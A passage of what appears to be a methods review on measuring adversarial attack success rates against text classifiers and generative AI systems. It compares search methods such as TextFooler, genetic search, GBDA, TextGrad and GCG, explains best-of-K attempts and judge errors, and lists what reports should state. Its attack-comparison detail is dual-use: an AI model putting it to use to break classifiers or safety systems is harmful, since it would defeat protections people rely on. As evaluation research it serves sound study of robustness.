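| Stricter rules | 10.6 | 12.0 | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler under both the original and the stricter rules, which reverses the ranking that the original papers implied. TextFooler's advantage in those papers came from its looser rules. The genetic search needed 42 times as many queries as TextFooler under the original rules and 164 times as many under the stricter ones.

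The 3.9-point lead is too large to be sampling error, but the 1.4-point lead might be sampling error, since treating the two runs as separate samples gives a margin of about ±3 points. Both searches attacked the same reviews, so counting the reviews that only one of them flipped could settle whether the smaller lead is real.

Both leads are much smaller than the effect of the rules, which changed each search's success rate by more than 80 points. They are also smaller than an inconsistency within the paper, which reports TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR as 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in another.

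In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a wider test that combined each search with three sources of replacement words, each with its own similarity checks. The sources were counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet and HowNet, a database that describes words by smaller units of meaning. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, in percent.

| Search | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
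|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 |
| Greedy, words ranked by gradient | 33.2 | 53.7 | 77.6 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 |
| Greedy, testing every replacement at each step | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 |

The full greedy search succeeds on 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of the same reviews, depending on where the replacement words come from and which checks apply. With HowNet, even a search that picks words in random order beats every search that uses counter-fitted embeddings. A paper that introduced a poor search together with a generous word list could therefore easily report a record success rate.

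The genetic search does well against TextFooler's quick search, but these results show that simpler methods often do as well or better. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and word source, the genetic search beat a beam search of width 8 only once, and it used more queries in 11 of them.

For white-box attacks, the useful comparison is between gradient and deletion rankings, because the rest of the search stays the same. In 12 of the 15 combinations, deleting or masking words produced a ranking at least as useful as the gradient's. Gradient ranking uses fewer queries, averaging 189 against 364 for deletion in the HowNet column, though those counts exclude the backward pass. If a paper added both gradient ranking and a better word list to an attack, a reader might credit the gradient with the whole improvement.

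The best search also depends on the compute allowed. Yoo and colleagues found that on Yelp and MR, searches that rank words once worked best with few queries, but slower searches overtook them as the number of queries grew. Li and colleagues tried genetic and particle swarm searches for their benchmark but dropped them because they were slow and performed poorly under the query cap. The cap would allow 1,000 queries for a 20-word review, less than a third of the average number the genetic search used in Morris and colleagues' test.

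### The quantity behind a rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in general terms when two attack success rates can be validly compared. They write about generative AI systems, where an attack succeeds if it draws out an undesirable response, and they exclude attacks that need a model's weights. Applying their account to white-box attacks on classifiers therefore extends it beyond the cases they cover.

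Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate among all such patients. If a trial compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, a higher figure for the new treatment would prove little, however many patients took part, because the periods differ. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure them accurately (measurement validity).

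For a classifier $h$, the quantity could be the probability

$$\alpha = P\big(h(A(x)) \neq y \text{ and } A(x) \text{ still has label } y \;\big|\; h(x) = y\big).$$

Here $x$ is a text drawn from a stated population, $y$ is its correct label, and $A(x)$ is the text that the attack returns. The symbol $A$ covers the whole procedure, including its word list, budget, constraints and number of attempts. Changing any of these, or the victim model, changes $\alpha$.

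On this view, the two GBDA figures on AG News may both be accurate estimates of different quantities. Attacking more texts would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between datasets. TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of SST-2 sentences and 74.5% of AG News items, but this doesn't show that topic classifiers are built more robustly than sentiment classifiers. News items are longer and have four possible labels, and the words that determine their labels may have fewer substitutes. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar objection to comparing attack success rates on one system across different kinds of harmful request, since the requests in one category may be easier.

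### One try or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched quantities is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $(1-p)^K$ is the probability that every attempt fails. With $p = 3\%$ and $K = 100$, the probability of at least one success is 95%, so a method that rarely succeeds on a single try can have a high success rate over 100 tries. One published comparison, which has been criticised, gave one method a single try and the other 392. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

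A classifier normally gives the same label every time it reads the same text, so repeated attempts help only if the attack itself is random. GBDA can draw up to 100 texts, and TextGrad up to 220 if it uses all ten restarts, while TextFooler follows a fixed procedure and makes one attempt. If every draw had a 3% chance of success, the success rate would be 46% after TextGrad's first 20 draws and 99.9% after all 220. In practice the chance varies, because each restart optimises its probabilities afresh and some texts are much harder to attack than others.

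Because of those differences between texts, readers also can't convert between single-draw and many-draw success rates. Suppose two attacks both succeed 10% of the time on a single draw. The first always flips the same 10% of texts and never flips the rest, so its success rate over 100 draws is still 10%. The second has a 10% chance of flipping any text on each draw, so it flips nearly 100% of texts at least once in 100 draws.

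Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each request at various levels of randomness in the system's output. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the highest levels. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more randomness spread small chances of success over more requests.

A white-box attacker can legitimately make multiple attempts, but it is a problem if a paper compares a best-of-100 success rate with a one-attempt rate or doesn't report the number of attempts.

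Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-$K$ rate also show that the method beats plain repetition. For a classifier, the closest equivalent to plain repetition is making $K$ random edits under the same rules. A test of suffix attacks on IMDB by He and colleagues included this kind of baseline, and random suffixes flipped the Qwen2.5 classifier's label on almost as many reviews as GCG did. The gradient could still have saved a lot of work, which the success rate doesn't measure.

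### Errors in the meaning check

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, they may measure it with different errors. In Chouldechova and colleagues' setting, a person or a program acts as judge and decides whether each response counts as a success. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

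$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Measured rates can therefore differ between systems with the same true rate, even when the same judge scores both with equal overall accuracy.

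With a classifier, the uncertain part is whether the text has kept its correct label, so the meaning check takes the judge's place. Suppose an attack finds a flip for a share $F$ of texts, and a share $v$ of those flips are valid. If the check accepts a fraction $t$ of the valid flips and a fraction $f$ of the invalid ones, then

$$\text{reported rate} = F\,[\,t v + f(1 - v)\,], \qquad \text{true rate} = F v.$$

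The following invented numbers are for two attacks, one that takes replacements from a synonym dictionary and one that takes fluent replacements from a language model. The check is less likely to reject the fluent ones.

| | Synonym dictionary | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flipped | 90% | 90% |
| Flips that are valid | 80% | 50% |
| Valid flips accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Invalid flips accepted | 20% | 80% |
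| Reported success rate | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| True success rate | 72% | 45% |

The reported rates put the attacks in the wrong order, although both faced the same check with the same threshold.

Most attacks apply the check during the search and try another edit if it rejects one, which gives the check more chances to accept an invalid edit. If its errors are independent, a check that wrongly accepts 5% of invalid flips has a 92% chance of accepting at least one out of 50. A more thorough search will therefore find more mistakes by both the check and the classifier.

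The human tests described earlier suggest that counting only valid adversarial examples could change how attacks rank. On SST-2, TextGrad has a higher success rate than TextFooler, 93.5% to 82.8%. But an estimated 42% or so of TextGrad's adversarial examples are valid, compared with about 96% of TextFooler's, which would reduce the rates to about 39% and 80%.

I wouldn't rely on that reversal, because the valid shares come from two studies with different texts and readers. The same correction puts BAE's valid share at 57% in one study and BAE-R's at about 37% in the other, so the readers may also have differed in strictness. A proper comparison would have the same readers judge altered texts from both attacks, mixed with unaltered ones.

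### What a report should state

For others to compare its success rate, a report needs to give at least the following:

- The exact checkpoint of the victim model, since "BERT" could mean any of the three models in the AG News comparison. If the checkpoint isn't public, the report should give the training settings and clean accuracy.
- The sample, including the dataset split, the number of texts and how the authors chose them.
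- The denominator, as a count of texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.
- The budget and its unit, such as words, tokens or characters, and how the software rounds a percentage. For attacks that use penalties instead of limits, the report should give the weight for each dataset and the average amount of change.
- The constraints, including the source of replacement words, the number of candidates, every similarity threshold and the name of the encoder that measures similarity. Human labels for a sample of altered texts show how well the constraints worked.
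- The compute, counting backward passes as well as queries, and any work on a substitute model.
- The number of restarts and final draws that count as one attack.
- The uncertainty, with an interval for sampling error and the spread across repeated attacks and training runs.

Publishing the outcome of every attempt on every text also helps. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With full records, a reader could calculate the success rate a best-of-100 attack would have had with one try, or exclude successes that changed more than 10% of the words.

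Recent papers meet these requirements unevenly. The 2025 phishing study gives the number of emails that each classifier got right before and after the attack, so readers can calculate the success rate. *PivotAttack* (2026) defines its denominator ambiguously. He and colleagues specify the iterations, suffix length and number of candidates for GCG, but their rates are based on about 100 reviews per model.

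*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) comes closer to the full list, though its attack has access only to the victim model's labels. The attack runs three existing ones in sequence and stops when one finds an acceptable flip. Chen and colleagues attack only correctly classified texts, take 1,000 samples for each test and average three runs. They allow changes to 10% of the words and require a similarity of at least 0.9. The three attacks share a limit of 1,000 queries, the same limit a single attack gets.

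Chen and colleagues don't give the size of the Qwen2.5 model they attack or name the encoder behind the similarity score. They list the average length of SST-2 texts as eight words, and changing one word in eight exceeds the 10% word limit. Either the successful attacks were on longer sentences or the software rounds the limit up.

The published results for OASIS include no confidence intervals and no spread across the three runs, although some of the comparisons are very close. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, OASIS succeeds on 42.0% of texts and an earlier combination of attacks on 41.6%. With at most 1,000 texts, each rate has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and averaging three runs on the same texts wouldn't remove it. Without a count of the texts on which only one method succeeded, readers can't tell whether the 0.4-point lead is real.
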